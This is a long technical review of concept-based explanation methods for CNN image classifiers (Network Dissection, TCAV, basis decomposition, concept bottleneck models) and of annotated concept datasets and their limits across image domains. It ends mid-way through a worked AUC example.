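# Annotated concept datasets and the cost of explaining CNN image classifiers in new domains

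## How a classifier is explained with named concepts, and where labels enter

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra", "living room" or "severe arthritis". Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) do this well, but the reasons for any one answer are encoded in millions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret directly. One family of methods explains a network in terms of concepts, which are visual properties that people can name and recognise in an image. A concept can be an object such as a bed, a part of an object, a texture such as "striped", a colour, or a clinical sign such as a bone spur. A typical explanation would be that the "zebra" score rises with stripes, or that the "living room" score depends largely on walls and sofas.

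To give such an explanation, an analyst needs images in which people have already labelled the stripes, walls and sofas. A set of images labelled for this purpose is called a concept dataset, or in some papers a probe dataset. Its labels suit a particular image domain, meaning a body of images that share subject matter, imaging method and vocabulary, such as street photographs, mammograms or satellite images. A dataset with labels for beds and lamps will probably be of little use for explaining a mammogram classifier. How much this mismatch matters depends on the explanation method, because methods use labels at different steps and in different forms.

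### From an image to a grid of vectors

A CNN passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has filters, which are small blocks of weights learned in training, and slides each filter across its input. At each position, a filter produces one number, its activation. A layer with D filters therefore turns the image into a grid with a vector of D numbers at each position. In ResNet18, a small and widely used network, the last convolutional layer has 512 filters and produces a 7 by 7 grid for the standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, giving 49 vectors of 512 numbers, each describing the patch of image around its position. The space of all such vectors is the layer's feature space.

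Patches with similar content tend to produce vectors that point in similar directions. In the layers near the output, a flat boundary is often enough to separate the vectors of patches that show some concept from the vectors of patches that do not. This allows a very simple test for the concept at position p:

w · x − b > 0

Here x is the activation vector at p, w is the concept direction, along which activations in feature space grow when the concept is present, and b is a threshold. Together, w and b make a concept detector. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) illustrates the rule with five detectors, for car, plane, sky, red and white. A patch from a red car passes the tests for "car" and "red" and fails the other three. Applying a detector at all 49 positions gives a coarse map of where its concept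 appears.

The vectors have no names. Labelled images provide the evidence that one direction corresponds to cars and another to the colour red. The labels may be dense, marking the pixels that show the concept, or image-level, recording only that the concept appears somewhere in the image.

### Network Dissection

The simplest candidate for a concept direction is a single filter. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) takes each filter in a layer (called a "unit" in the paper) and looks for a concept whose labelled pixels coincide with the places where the filter is most active.

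The first steps use no labels. The analyst runs a concept dataset through the network and records the unit's activations at every position of every image. Bau and colleagues used Broden, a collection of labelled everyday images that they assembled for the purpose. The analyst then sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of activations exceed. For each image, the analyst interpolates the unit's coarse activation map to the resolution of the labels and keeps the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form a binary mask M, which marks where the unit responds strongly.

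Labels come in at the comparison. For a concept such as "bed", every image has a second mask L, which contains the pixels that people labelled as bed. The score of the unit for that concept is the intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over the images in the dataset. The sums exclude images with no labels in the concept's category (texture, for example), because missing labels there would unfairly lower the unit's IoU. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the unit is named after the one with the highest IoU.

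The 4 by 4 grid of pixels below illustrates the arithmetic. L marks pixels that people labelled "bed", M marks pixels in the unit's mask, B marks pixels in both, and a dot marks pixels in neither.

```
.  .  .  .
.  M  M  .
.  B  B  L
.  L  L  L
```

The mask has 4 pixels, the label has 6, and they share 2. The union has 4 + 6 − 2 = 8 pixels, so the IoU for this image alone is 2/8 = 0.25. In a second image, a bed fills 12 pixels and the unit stays below its threshold everywhere. Including this image leaves the intersection at 2 and increases the union to 20, so the score over both images is 0.10. The unit still gets the name "bed", although its mask covers only a third of the first bed and none of the second.

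A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because the mask is set to cover only 0.5% of all pixels. If all images count towards the sums and a concept fills one eighth of all pixels, even a mask that lies wholly inside the concept scores only 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. Very widespread concepts, such as forest in satellite pictures that are half forest, can therefore hardly pass. Bau and colleagues treat the cut-off as a convention. They report that other values change the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks.

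The automatic names are moderately accurate. Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a name fitted the image patches that activated a unit most strongly, using units of AlexNet, an early CNN, for which people had already agreed on a description. In the top convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names, against 91% of descriptions written by people. In the bottom layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the bottom layer to Broden having too few of the simple colours and textures that these units respond to. When Broden lacks the right word, the procedure may choose a related one. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method, show a unit that people described as "windows" and the procedure named "chequered". They also warn that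 a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, however clear its meaning is to a human viewer. This is a serious limitation for a classifier in another image domain, since most of its concepts could be missing from Broden.

To test whether single filters are meaningful, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated AlexNet's feature space, which scrambles the filters without affecting the network's ability to classify. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so single filters are better candidates for concept detectors than random directions. They may not be the best candidates, though, and later methods search more widely. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) contrasts Network Dissection, which uses one filter per concept, with Net2Vec, which learns a weighted combination of filters for each concept.

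### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which reversed the order of work. The analyst first chooses a concept, then finds its direction, and then measures whether that direction matters for a class.

The analyst collects a set of images that show the concept, for instance striped things, and a set of random images. Sorting images into these two sets is the only concept labelling the method requires, and each label applies to a whole image. The network turns both sets into activations, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart. The concept activation vector is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. This concept direction is in a somewhat different space from the one above, because TCAV takes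 in the complete output of a layer at once, as Schwalbe (2022) points out in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of such methods. For the last layer of ResNet18, this would mean one vector of 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers per image.

The next step uses images of the class under study, say zebras, and needs no concept labels for them. For each zebra image x the analyst computes how the zebra score changes when the activations move a very small step along the concept direction v:

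S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In this formula, f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network up to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If the step raises the zebra score in 170 of 200 images, the TCAV score is 0.85. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a concept with a weak but consistent effect can get the same TCAV score as one with a strong effect.

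Any two sets of pictures yield some direction, even if they don't differ in any meaningful way. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a network they studied, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

The method is attractive for new domains. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, which was enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the network than the other concepts they tried. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4 on photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the relevant clinical signs had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For grade 1, aneurysms typical of a higher grade also scored high, which was consistent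 with the network's known tendency to grade these cases as 2. Such findings are useful to an analyst. But although pictures of arms are freely available online, a search engine probably could not replace the eye specialist who recognises the aneurysms.

TCAV uses one direction both to recognise a concept and to test its influence, which can give wrong results. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes the direction along which a network writes a concept into its activations from the direction that reads it out. Let an activation vector be x = αs + βd, where α is the strength of the concept, s is the writing direction, and d is a direction of variation unrelated to the concept. A good detector must not respond to d, so it must be orthogonal to d, whatever the direction of s. In two dimensions, with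 s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1), the detector w = (1, −1) recovers α exactly. Suppose the class score is the first coordinate plus twice the second. Adding one unit of the concept then raises the score by 1, but a step along w lowers it by 1, so testing influence along w, as TCAV does, would give the wrong sign. The 2025 paper therefore measures influence along the writing direction, as Pahde and colleagues had proposed the year before. It still needs labels, because it names the directions using Network Dissection and an annotated dataset.

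### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

TCAV tests one concept at a time, and its scores for different concepts do not sum to a meaningful total. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) aimed to account for the whole class score, including the part that no concept explains.

In many CNNs the last step is linear. The network averages the activation vectors over the grid into one vector a, and the score of a class is w · a plus a constant, where w now stands for the weights of that class. This w is itself a direction in feature space, so one can try to build it out of concept directions:

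w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is a concept direction, each s is the coefficient for how much of that concept goes into the class, and r is the residual, the part of w left over. The analyst adds concepts one by one, each time choosing the one that shrinks the residual most while keeping all the coefficients positive. Zhou and colleagues require positive coefficients because people find "partly made of sofa" easier to grasp than "partly made of the absence of sofa". Multiplying both sides by a splits an image's score into one contribution per concept, each with a heat map of where in the image it arises.

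Concept labels are needed only to learn the directions q, before the decomposition starts. Zhou and colleagues trained a detector for each concept on single grid positions, which required a label at each position for whether the concept was present. They got these labels by shrinking Broden's pixel labels to the size of the grid. They kept 660 object and part concepts with at least 10 images each, about 30,000 images in all, used 20 negative examples for every positive one, and retrained the detectors in five rounds on the negatives they had misclassified.

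For one picture that a network classified as a living room, the concept "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3%, "table" 6.25%, and the residual 40.2%. Concepts with smaller contributions made up the rest. The decomposition can also show that a correct classification rests partly on an odd concept. For example, VGG16, another standard CNN, recognised a crosswalk correctly, but "airplane" contributed to the score.

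The residual is the method's most useful feature for anyone who doubts a concept dataset, because it measures how much the vocabulary misses. For ResNet50 on scene classification, the mean residual was 65.9%, even though the 660 concepts came from the same general kind of photograph that the network classifies. A larger vocabulary might lower it, but Zhou and colleagues see no guarantee that it would ever approach zero, since a network may rely on visual features that people have no word for.

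### Concept bottleneck models

The methods so far explain an already trained classifier. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the explanation into the classifier. In a concept bottleneck model, one part, g, predicts concept values from the image x, and a second part, f, computes the class from those values alone, so the output is f(g(x)). To convert an ordinary CNN, one resizes a layer to have one unit per concept and adds a training penalty for each unit's deviation from its concept label.

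Training data therefore come in triples: an image x, its concept labels c and its class y. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns separately. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. In joint training, f and g learn together by minimising the class error plus a weight λ times the concept error. With λ close to zero, the result is an ordinary network, and with a small λ, the learned "concepts" can drift from what the labels meant if that improves class prediction. After training, the model needs no more concept labels.

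The labels have to cover the classifier's own training images. For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues had 36,369 examples, each with ten clinical readings made by radiologists. For birds, they had 11,788 photographs labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The bird labels were noisy, so they replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, all crows are given that label. With 200 species, this leaves 200 × 112 = 22,400 values to get right, instead of about 1.3 million if each photograph were labelled separately. This works for birds because species largely determines plumage, but it would not work for knees, since two patients with the same grade of arthritis can show different signs.

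The bottleneck has little effect on accuracy. On the knee data, the jointly trained model had a slightly lower root mean square error in predicting the grade than a standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On the bird data, its classification error was somewhat higher (19.9% against 17.5%). Koh and colleagues also trained linear detectors on the activations of the standard networks. These detectors misjudged 9.3% of the bird attributes, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models, and were also clearly worse on the knee data. A network trained only on classes may not have a feature space arranged around the concepts that experts use, which could also affect the other methods. So when a detector fails in a new domain, the cause may be the labels, the network's feature space, or both.

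The main benefit of concept labels is that they let people correct the model. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that one value and read off the new prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that, on images of skin lesions, correcting all concepts raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% in a model with concept labels from clinicians. In a model whose labels came from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 68.8%. The gap was wider on bird photographs, where the model with human labels gained 31 points and the CLIP-labelled model lost 40, though those figures come from a single training run. Before any correction, however, the CLIP-labelled bird model was far more accurate, at 84.8% against 39.6%. On that evidence, someone who only wants good predictions from a bottleneck would have little reason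 to pay for human labels.

### Dense labels and image-level labels

The table sets out what each method asks of the people who label.

| Method | Form of label | Step at which concept labels enter |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Dense; whole-image for textures and scenes | Scoring and naming the units |
| TCAV | Image-level | Training the linear classifier that gives the direction |
| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Dense | Training the detectors, before the decomposition |
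| Concept bottleneck models | Image-level, or one set per class | Training the classifier itself |

Dense labels can be converted into image-level labels without further annotation, since an image with any pixel labelled "bed" contains a bed. Image-level labels cannot be converted into dense ones, so the method has to be chosen before the labelling. On a 7 by 7 grid, one densely labelled image also supplies 49 labelled vectors, and the detector learns from the patch that shows the concept. With an image-level label, the linear classifier receives the stripes together with the grass behind the zebra, and if all the striped pictures contain grass, the labels do not determine which of the two it learns. Schwalbe adds that it is hard to locate a concept within an image using image-level labels alone.

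Interpretable Basis Decomposition shrinks its label masks to the grid, where each position in a 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. This removes most of the detail in an annotator's outline of a lamp, so a rough outline would probably work as well as a pixel-precise one. Network Dissection compares masks at the resolution of the labels, so the outline does affect its score, though only modestly because an enlarged 7 by 7 map is so blurred.

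### The problem in a new domain

Whichever method the analyst picks, it depends at some step on suitable labelled images. Doumanoglou and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2023 paper that an annotated concept dataset may make explanations more faithful, but that annotation is costly, especially when the labels must be dense. They add that because concept datasets are domain-specific, explaining CNN classifiers for different domains "can become even more costly". They give this as their motivation for a method that finds concept directions without labels.

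*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) states that models trained on human concept labels scale poorly because annotating every concept takes so much labour. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states that many domains have no datasets with concept labels, including its own, the detection of defects in pictures of objects.

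The claim is plausible, but Doumanoglou and colleagues assert it without measuring it. All their experiments use Broden as the concept dataset and networks trained on ImageNet or Places365, two large collections of ordinary photographs. They do not test Broden's labels on a classifier from another domain, and they give no figure, in hours or money, for labelling a new dataset.

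## Which annotated concept datasets exist and what they cover

An analyst has to pay for new concept labels only if nobody has labelled suitable images. Several large labelled datasets cover ordinary photographs. A few smaller ones cover medical images, mostly of skin, and many other domains seem to have none made for the purpose.

### Broden

Bau and colleagues built Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) by combining five existing datasets. Three of them, ADE, Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part, contain outlines of objects and their parts. OpenSurfaces contains outlines of materials, and the fifth is the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD). Schwalbe gives the total as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The table shows how the concepts divide into categories, and its last column gives the counts for Broden+, a later revision.

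| Category | Source of the labels | Concepts in Broden | Average images per concept | Concepts in Broden+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | ADE | 468 | 38 | 365 |
| Object | ADE, Pascal-Context | 584 | 491 | 335 |
| Part | ADE, Pascal-Part | 234 | 854 | 152 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 32 | 1,703 | 26 |
| Texture | DTD | 47 | 140 | 47 |
| Colour | Computer program | 11 | 59,250 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1,376 | | 925 |

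The source datasets used different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms so that each concept corresponded to one English word. They ignored words for position and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". A black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. A program assigns the colour labels, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

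Broden required only ten images per concept. That may be enough to name a filter, but a detector trained on ten images would probably be unreliable. Scenes have especially few images, with an average of 38 each.

Each image also has labels from only part of the vocabulary. Material labels exist only for the OpenSurfaces images and texture labels only for the DTD images, which are mostly close-ups. A striped sofa in an ADE photograph therefore has labels for "sofa" and some colours, but not for "striped". An analyst cannot use Broden's labels to test whether a network treats striped sofas differently from plain ones.

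The category counts add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the stated total of 1,197. Neither the original paper nor the extended account by Zhou and colleagues explains the difference. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released with the method suggests that some names belong to more than one category. Objects and parts in ADE share a single list of names, so the table could count the single concept "door" twice, once for the door of a room and once for the door of a car. Scene and colour names have a suffix in the code that keeps them separate from all other names, so the overlap must be among objects, parts, materials and textures. Materials and textures have only 79 names between them, so at least 100 of the 179 extra entries would have to be names used for both an object and a part.

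The Network Dissection code assigns each concept name to the one category in which its coverage is largest. A filter that responds to car doors could therefore be counted as an "object" detector, so the split between objects and parts in published results is only approximate.

Broden is easy to use, which may partly explain its popularity. The download is about 1 GB, and a light version of the Network Dissection code takes about half an hour for ResNet18. Broden is still used even when the explanation method needs no concept labels. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) took the concepts for *CE-FAM* from a model trained on images and text, but still needed Broden's pixel labels to check whether the method highlighted the right regions.

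### Broden+

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018) revised Broden for *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* because the dataset was too unbalanced for training one network to recognise scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures together. They kept an object only if it appeared in at least 50 images and covered at least 50,000 pixels, and a part only if it appeared in at least 20 images. They removed inconsistent objects and parts by hand and merged rare materials, for example "concrete" into "stone". They also mapped more than 400 ADE scene names to the 365 names used in Places365.

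The result, Broden+, has 57,095 images: 22,210 from ADE, 19,142 from OpenSurfaces, 10,103 from the two Pascal sets and 5,640 from DTD. Schwalbe lists 1,002 concepts for it, but the five categories add up to 925. The other 77 correspond to a row in Xiao and colleagues' table for objects with labelled parts, and these objects are presumably already in the object count.

Broden+ is probably the better choice for training concept detectors, because every object has a reasonable number of examples. For naming filters, the loss of 249 object names may matter more. The missing colour labels matter little, since a program can add them to any colour photograph. They are also the only labels in Broden that an analyst could produce for a new domain with almost no effort, although for an X-ray they would only be black, grey and white.

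### Other photographs: faces, road signs, birds and animals

Schwalbe's 2022 review lists 18 datasets that researchers had used for explanation with labelled concepts. Besides Broden and Broden+, two of these, ImageNet and MS COCO, contain diverse photographs. ImageNet has image-level labels for thousands of kinds of objects. MS COCO, an object detection dataset, has 118,287 training images, in which annotators marked points such as people's eyes and wrists. Schwalbe showed earlier that a program can turn these points into dense labels for nine body parts, without anyone outlining the parts by hand.

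Five of the 18 datasets contain faces. The largest, CelebA, has 202,599 portraits of 10,177 celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "bald" or "moustache". FASSEG has outlines of eyes, noses and mouths, but for only 270 images. Two datasets cover German traffic signs. For one of them, researchers located the letters automatically, because a letter always sits in the same place on a given sign. Three more datasets contain computer-generated shapes, which are useful for testing a method before trying it on real images.

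The standard dataset for birds is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011). Crowd workers labelled its photographs with 312 binary attributes and the locations of 15 body parts. The attributes cover far fewer than 312 distinct properties, such as wing colour and beak shape, because each possible colour of the wing is a separate attribute. Most later work uses the 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept after dropping those that applied to too few species.

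Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 photographs of 50 animal classes and 85 attributes. Its labels apply to whole classes, so every zebra photograph is labeled "stripes", even if it shows only the animal's head. Some attributes, such as "smelly" and "timid", are not visible, so they are of no use as visual concepts.

### Medical images

Dermatology is the medical field best covered by annotated concept datasets. *SkinCon* (2023) has 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin disease photographs, and 656 from a second collection chosen for its range of skin tones. Dermatologists labelled all of them for 48 clinical concepts. Only 22 of the concepts appear in at least 50 of the Fitzpatrick 17k images, so fewer than half may be usable. The paper calls the images "densely annotated" because each has labels for many concepts, but the labels do not mark where in the image a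 concept appears, so Network Dissection could not use them.

Earlier datasets dealt with a single disease. PH2 and Derm7pt contain images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier held against the skin. In Derm7pt, experts labelled about 1,000 lesions with the criteria of the seven-point checklist, which doctors use to recognise melanoma. The newer DermaCon-IN has 5,450 ordinary clinical photographs from outpatient clinics in South India. Its concepts are nearly the same as SkinCon's, with some additions such as nail abnormalities.

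The largest set, SkinLex, appeared in October 2026. Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, created it by merging SkinCon and DermaCon-IN with two collections of captioned images, MM-Skin and PASSION. Its 20,411 records are annotated with SkinCon's 48 concepts. Clinicians labelled the concepts in 9,047 records. For the other 11,364 (56%), a language model extracted the concepts from what experts had written about the image.

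The extracted labels are weaker evidence. Caption writers usually mention the concepts that are present, but they may leave some out, and SkinLex records those as absent. Wermelinger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and write that people still need to check the model's output.

The sources also contribute unevenly. DermaCon-IN has no examples of "sclerosis", "blue" or "warty", while MM-Skin supplies between 80% and 97% of the examples of each. PASSION, which covers skin conditions in sub-Saharan Africa, supplies 92.4% of the examples of "excoriation" (scratch marks). A detector trained on the excoriation labels could learn to recognise the general look of PASSION's photographs instead of scratch marks, and an analyst could not tell this from its accuracy on SkinLex. Analysts should therefore check each concept's sources before using a merged set.

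Wermelinger and colleagues used SkinLex to test how much a clinical vocabulary covers. They trained a classifier to sort the records into nine disease groups from the 48 concept labels alone. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random record from a disease group above a random record from outside it, averaged 85.6% over the nine groups, where 50% is chance. The same type of classifier reached 89.1% with image features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. The 48 concepts therefore capture most of what the image features offer for this coarse task. However, for MM-Skin the language model took both the concepts and the diagnosis from the same text, which may inflate the result.

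They then removed concepts one at a time. They could drop up to 18 of the 48 without a significant fall in AUC, but only 8 without a significant fall in average precision, which is more sensitive to rare groups. No single type of concept was enough. In that series of runs, the full set had an AUC of 82.9%, against 71.1% for shapes alone and 69.0% for colours alone. These results favour building new concept datasets from a short list that mixes different kinds of concept. The dropped concepts may still be useful for explanation, since a network may respond to a sign that adds nothing to the diagnosis.

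Less concept-annotated data exists outside dermatology. Koh and colleagues used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study, and their version of the data covers 4,172 patients. They kept the ten clinical signs for which more than 5% of the images differed from the most common value. WBCAtt has 10,298 microscope images of white blood cells, annotated with 11 attributes, such as the shape of the nucleus, that its creators defined with pathologists. Schwalbe notes that the retina labels Kim and colleagues used are not freely available.

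### The sets side by side

| Domain | Dataset | Images | Concepts | Form of label | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes and objects | Broden | 63,305 | 1,197 | Dense; image-level for scenes and textures | Annotators of the source datasets; a program for colours |
| Everyday scenes and objects | Broden+ | 57,095 | 925 | As in Broden | As in Broden, without colours |
| People | MS COCO body parts | 118,287 | 9 | Dense | A program, from points marked by people |
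| Faces | CelebA | 202,599 | 40 | Image-level | Paid annotators |
| Birds | CUB | 11,788 | 312 (112 in common use) | Image-level, plus part locations | Crowd workers |
| Animals | AwA2 | 37,322 | 85 | One set per class | Participants in psychology studies |
| Skin, clinical photographs | SkinCon | 3,886 | 48 | Image-level | Dermatologists |
| Skin, clinical photographs | DermaCon-IN | 5,450 | About 50 | Image-level | Clinical experts |
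| Skin, mixed | SkinLex | 20,411 | 48 | Image-level | Clinicians for 44%; a language model reading expert text for 56% |
| Skin, dermatoscope | Derm7pt | About 2,000, of 1,011 lesions | 7 | Per lesion | Dermatology experts |
| Knee X-rays | Osteoarthritis Initiative | 36,369 | 10 | Image-level | Radiologists |
| White blood cells | WBCAtt | 10,298 | 11 | Image-level | Annotators working with pathologists |

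Apart from Broden and its revision, almost every dataset in the table has image-level or class-level labels. None of the medical datasets has dense labels, so of the methods in the previous section, only TCAV and concept bottleneck models could use them as they are.

### Where the vocabularies come from

Almost none of these vocabularies began as a list of things a network might respond to. Broden took its objects from images that people had outlined to train and test segmentation systems, and its materials and textures from research on recognising surfaces. Its vocabulary is therefore broad, but the choice of marginal concepts is arbitrary.

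CUB's attributes come from an online field guide to birds. A field guide describes what distinguishes one species from another, so the attributes cover beaks, wings and plumage thoroughly but leave out the background. No combination of CUB attributes can show that a classifier recognises ducks partly by the water around them. AwA2 took its attributes from psychological research on how people think about animals, so some of them can't be seen in an image.

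The medical sets use clinical criteria. SkinCon follows the definitions in a dermatology textbook, Derm7pt follows a diagnostic checklist, and the knee readings come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collected them for its own research. Doctors will understand explanations in these terms, but the lists contain only signs of disease. A network may also have learned to use a ruler next to a mole or a marker on an X-ray film, and an analyst who suspects this has to add and label those concepts.

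### Domains with no concept dataset

None of the 18 datasets in Schwalbe's review covers pathology slides, chest X-rays, satellite images or industrial inspection. The review dates from 2022, so newer datasets may exist, but the 2025 anomaly detection paper from the previous section still found none with concept labels for industrial inspection. For pathology, MM-Skin includes some captioned slides of skin tissue, which cover only a small part of the field.

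These domains do have images labelled for other purposes, and an analyst should look there first, since Broden was built from such images. Satellite datasets often have dense labels for land cover, such as forest, water and roads, which could serve as concepts for a classifier that predicts something else. Chest X-ray datasets are harder to use because their labels are mostly findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and these are often the classes that the classifier predicts. Explaining a prediction of "fluid around the lungs" would require more detailed labels for the visual signs of fluid.

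This shortage has also shaped research on explanation methods. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) observes that the choice of concept dataset "has been almost entirely dictated by which datasets have concept labels", and names Broden and CUB as the two most commonly used. Most of what researchers know about how well these methods work therefore comes from images of rooms, streets and birds. An analyst with a mammogram classifier has little published evidence about how well they would work there, even if concept labels are available.

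## Why concept labels from one domain fail in another

An analyst who uses everyday photographs to explain a mammogram classifier may be trying to transfer the vocabulary, the concept direction or the finished explanation to the target domain, the image domain in which the classifier works. Some of these transfer better than others.

The vocabulary, a list of concept words with their definitions, carries over if people can recognise the same properties in the new images. A concept direction belongs to one layer of one network and has no meaning in another network. Even within the same network, directions learned in different layers can give different results. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, learned directions for "striped" in several layers of a ResNet50, all with detectors more than 96% accurate. In a late layer, stripes appeared to raise the "tiger"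 score, while in earlier layers they appeared to have no influence. An analyst can therefore reuse the labelled images, but must learn a new direction from them in the target classifier's feature space. That direction is useful only if it also picks out the concept in target-domain images.

The finished explanation, such as "sofas raise the 'living room' score", is the hardest of the three to reuse in another domain because it depends on the network, the direction and the images used for the measurement. Ramaswamy and colleagues got different explanations of the same network from two parts of Broden, and they advise choosing concept images that resemble the classifier's training images.

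Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, built concept bottleneck models in which CLIP scored how well each concept phrase fitted an image. They trained the step from concept scores to classes on photographs. With a vocabulary written by people, their bird model classified 78.5% of photographs correctly, but only 50.5% of paintings. The words still applied to paintings, since a painted cardinal is as red as a photographed one, but the concept scores and the weights learned for them no longer fitted. Part of the drop had nothing to do with concepts, because the accuracy of a plain linear classifier on CLIP's image features also fell, from 82.0% to 61.4%.

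Labels from another domain can fail for four reasons, and the remedy depends on which of them is at work.

### The vocabulary has no word for what matters

Radiologists call a breast mass "spiculated" when thin lines radiate from its edge, and they treat this as a warning sign of cancer. No label made for everyday photographs describes it. The closest labels in Broden are probably textures such as "cobwebbed" or "veined", and Network Dissection might give one of these to a unit that detects spiculated masses, as it did when it labelled a unit that detects windows "chequered".

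Vocabularies from the right domain have gaps too. When Nicolson and colleagues explained a melanoma classifier with the clinical signs in Derm7pt, they had to label rulers, black corners and black borders by hand. The detectors for these three concepts reached 80–90% accuracy, much higher than the detectors for the clinical signs. Filling a gap can therefore be easy if the missing concept is simple and the analyst already suspects it.

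The residual in Interpretable Basis Decomposition measures how much the vocabulary leaves unexplained, which can help reveal gaps that nobody suspects. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar measure for any layer by splitting the variance of the activations into a share for each concept, a share for the class or quantity that the network predicts, and an unexplained remainder. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, 30 concepts and age itself left about 22% of the variance in the prediction unexplained. The remainder can come from concepts missing from the list and from listed concepts that the network encodes in a way no linear method can capture. The method cannot separate these two sources or indicate what a missing concept might be.

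### One word covers different appearances

A concept label may suit the target domain even though its example images look different from what that domain contains. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) found this in *CoProNN* when they used Broden's texture concepts to explain how a ResNet50 recognises cheetahs, garter snakes, tigers, mud turtles and zebras. Broden's "striped" images came from animals, including tigers and fish, but its "dotted" and "chequered" images showed clothing or materials, or came from a drawing program, so the analyst had to rely on pictures of printed fabric to explain a cheetah by its spots.

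Chiaburu and colleagues scored each explanation by its cosine similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is perfect. Their own method, which finds the concept images nearest to the test image in feature space, scored above 0.99 for the tiger and the zebra, but only 0.12 for the cheetah, 0.33 for the snake and 0.23 for the turtle. The two high scores mean little, because the method ranked "striped" first for all five animals. This is probably because only the "striped" images had animals in them, so a turtle image was closer to them in feature space than to images of a chequered cloth.

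When Chiaburu and colleagues replaced Broden's images with ones generated from tailored descriptions such as "reptile with chequered shell", the same method scored above 0.9 for every animal. The comparison somewhat favors the tailored images, since "white animal with black stripes" nearly names the zebra. TCAV also scored lower with the tailored images than with Broden's for all five animals, so the choice of images was not its only problem. In a third run, with images generated from the bare texture words, the cheetah still scored just 0.17, because a texture word alone is too vague about how the texture should look, whether the images are generated or taken from Broden.

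These animals all appear in ordinary photographs, and the gap can widen further when the imaging method changes. A road photographed from a car fills the foreground and narrows towards the horizon, but in a satellite image it may be a thin pale line, which even thousands more street photographs would not show.

Some concepts transfer between domains better than others. Zeng and colleagues compared CLIP's scores on photographs and sketches and found that the scores for "red color" shifted far more than those for "round shape". They also describe a test that needs no images, which checks how close concept phrases lie to the difference between CLIP's vectors for "a sketch of an apple" and "a photo of an apple". "Shiny, waxy surface texture" was close and "leaf around the stem" was less so, which suggests that the leaf would transfer better. An analyst could sort a vocabulary this way before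 paying for labels, although the result is probably less reliable for mammograms, which must be rare among the captioned pictures that CLIP learned from.

### The direction includes the context

Even a concept that looks the same in both domains can have different surroundings. Dogs often stand on grass in outdoor photographs but are more likely to be near a sofa indoors. A linear classifier may learn these surroundings along with the dog.

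In a small example, three features describe each image: dog, grass and sofa. Within the images that contain a dog, and within those that do not, the three features are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The vector δ is the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. A direction w gives an image x the score w · x.

Now draw one random image with a dog and one without. The difference between their scores has mean w · δ. Each score has variance |w|², so the difference has variance 2|w|². The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

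AUC = Φ( w · δ / (√2 |w|) )

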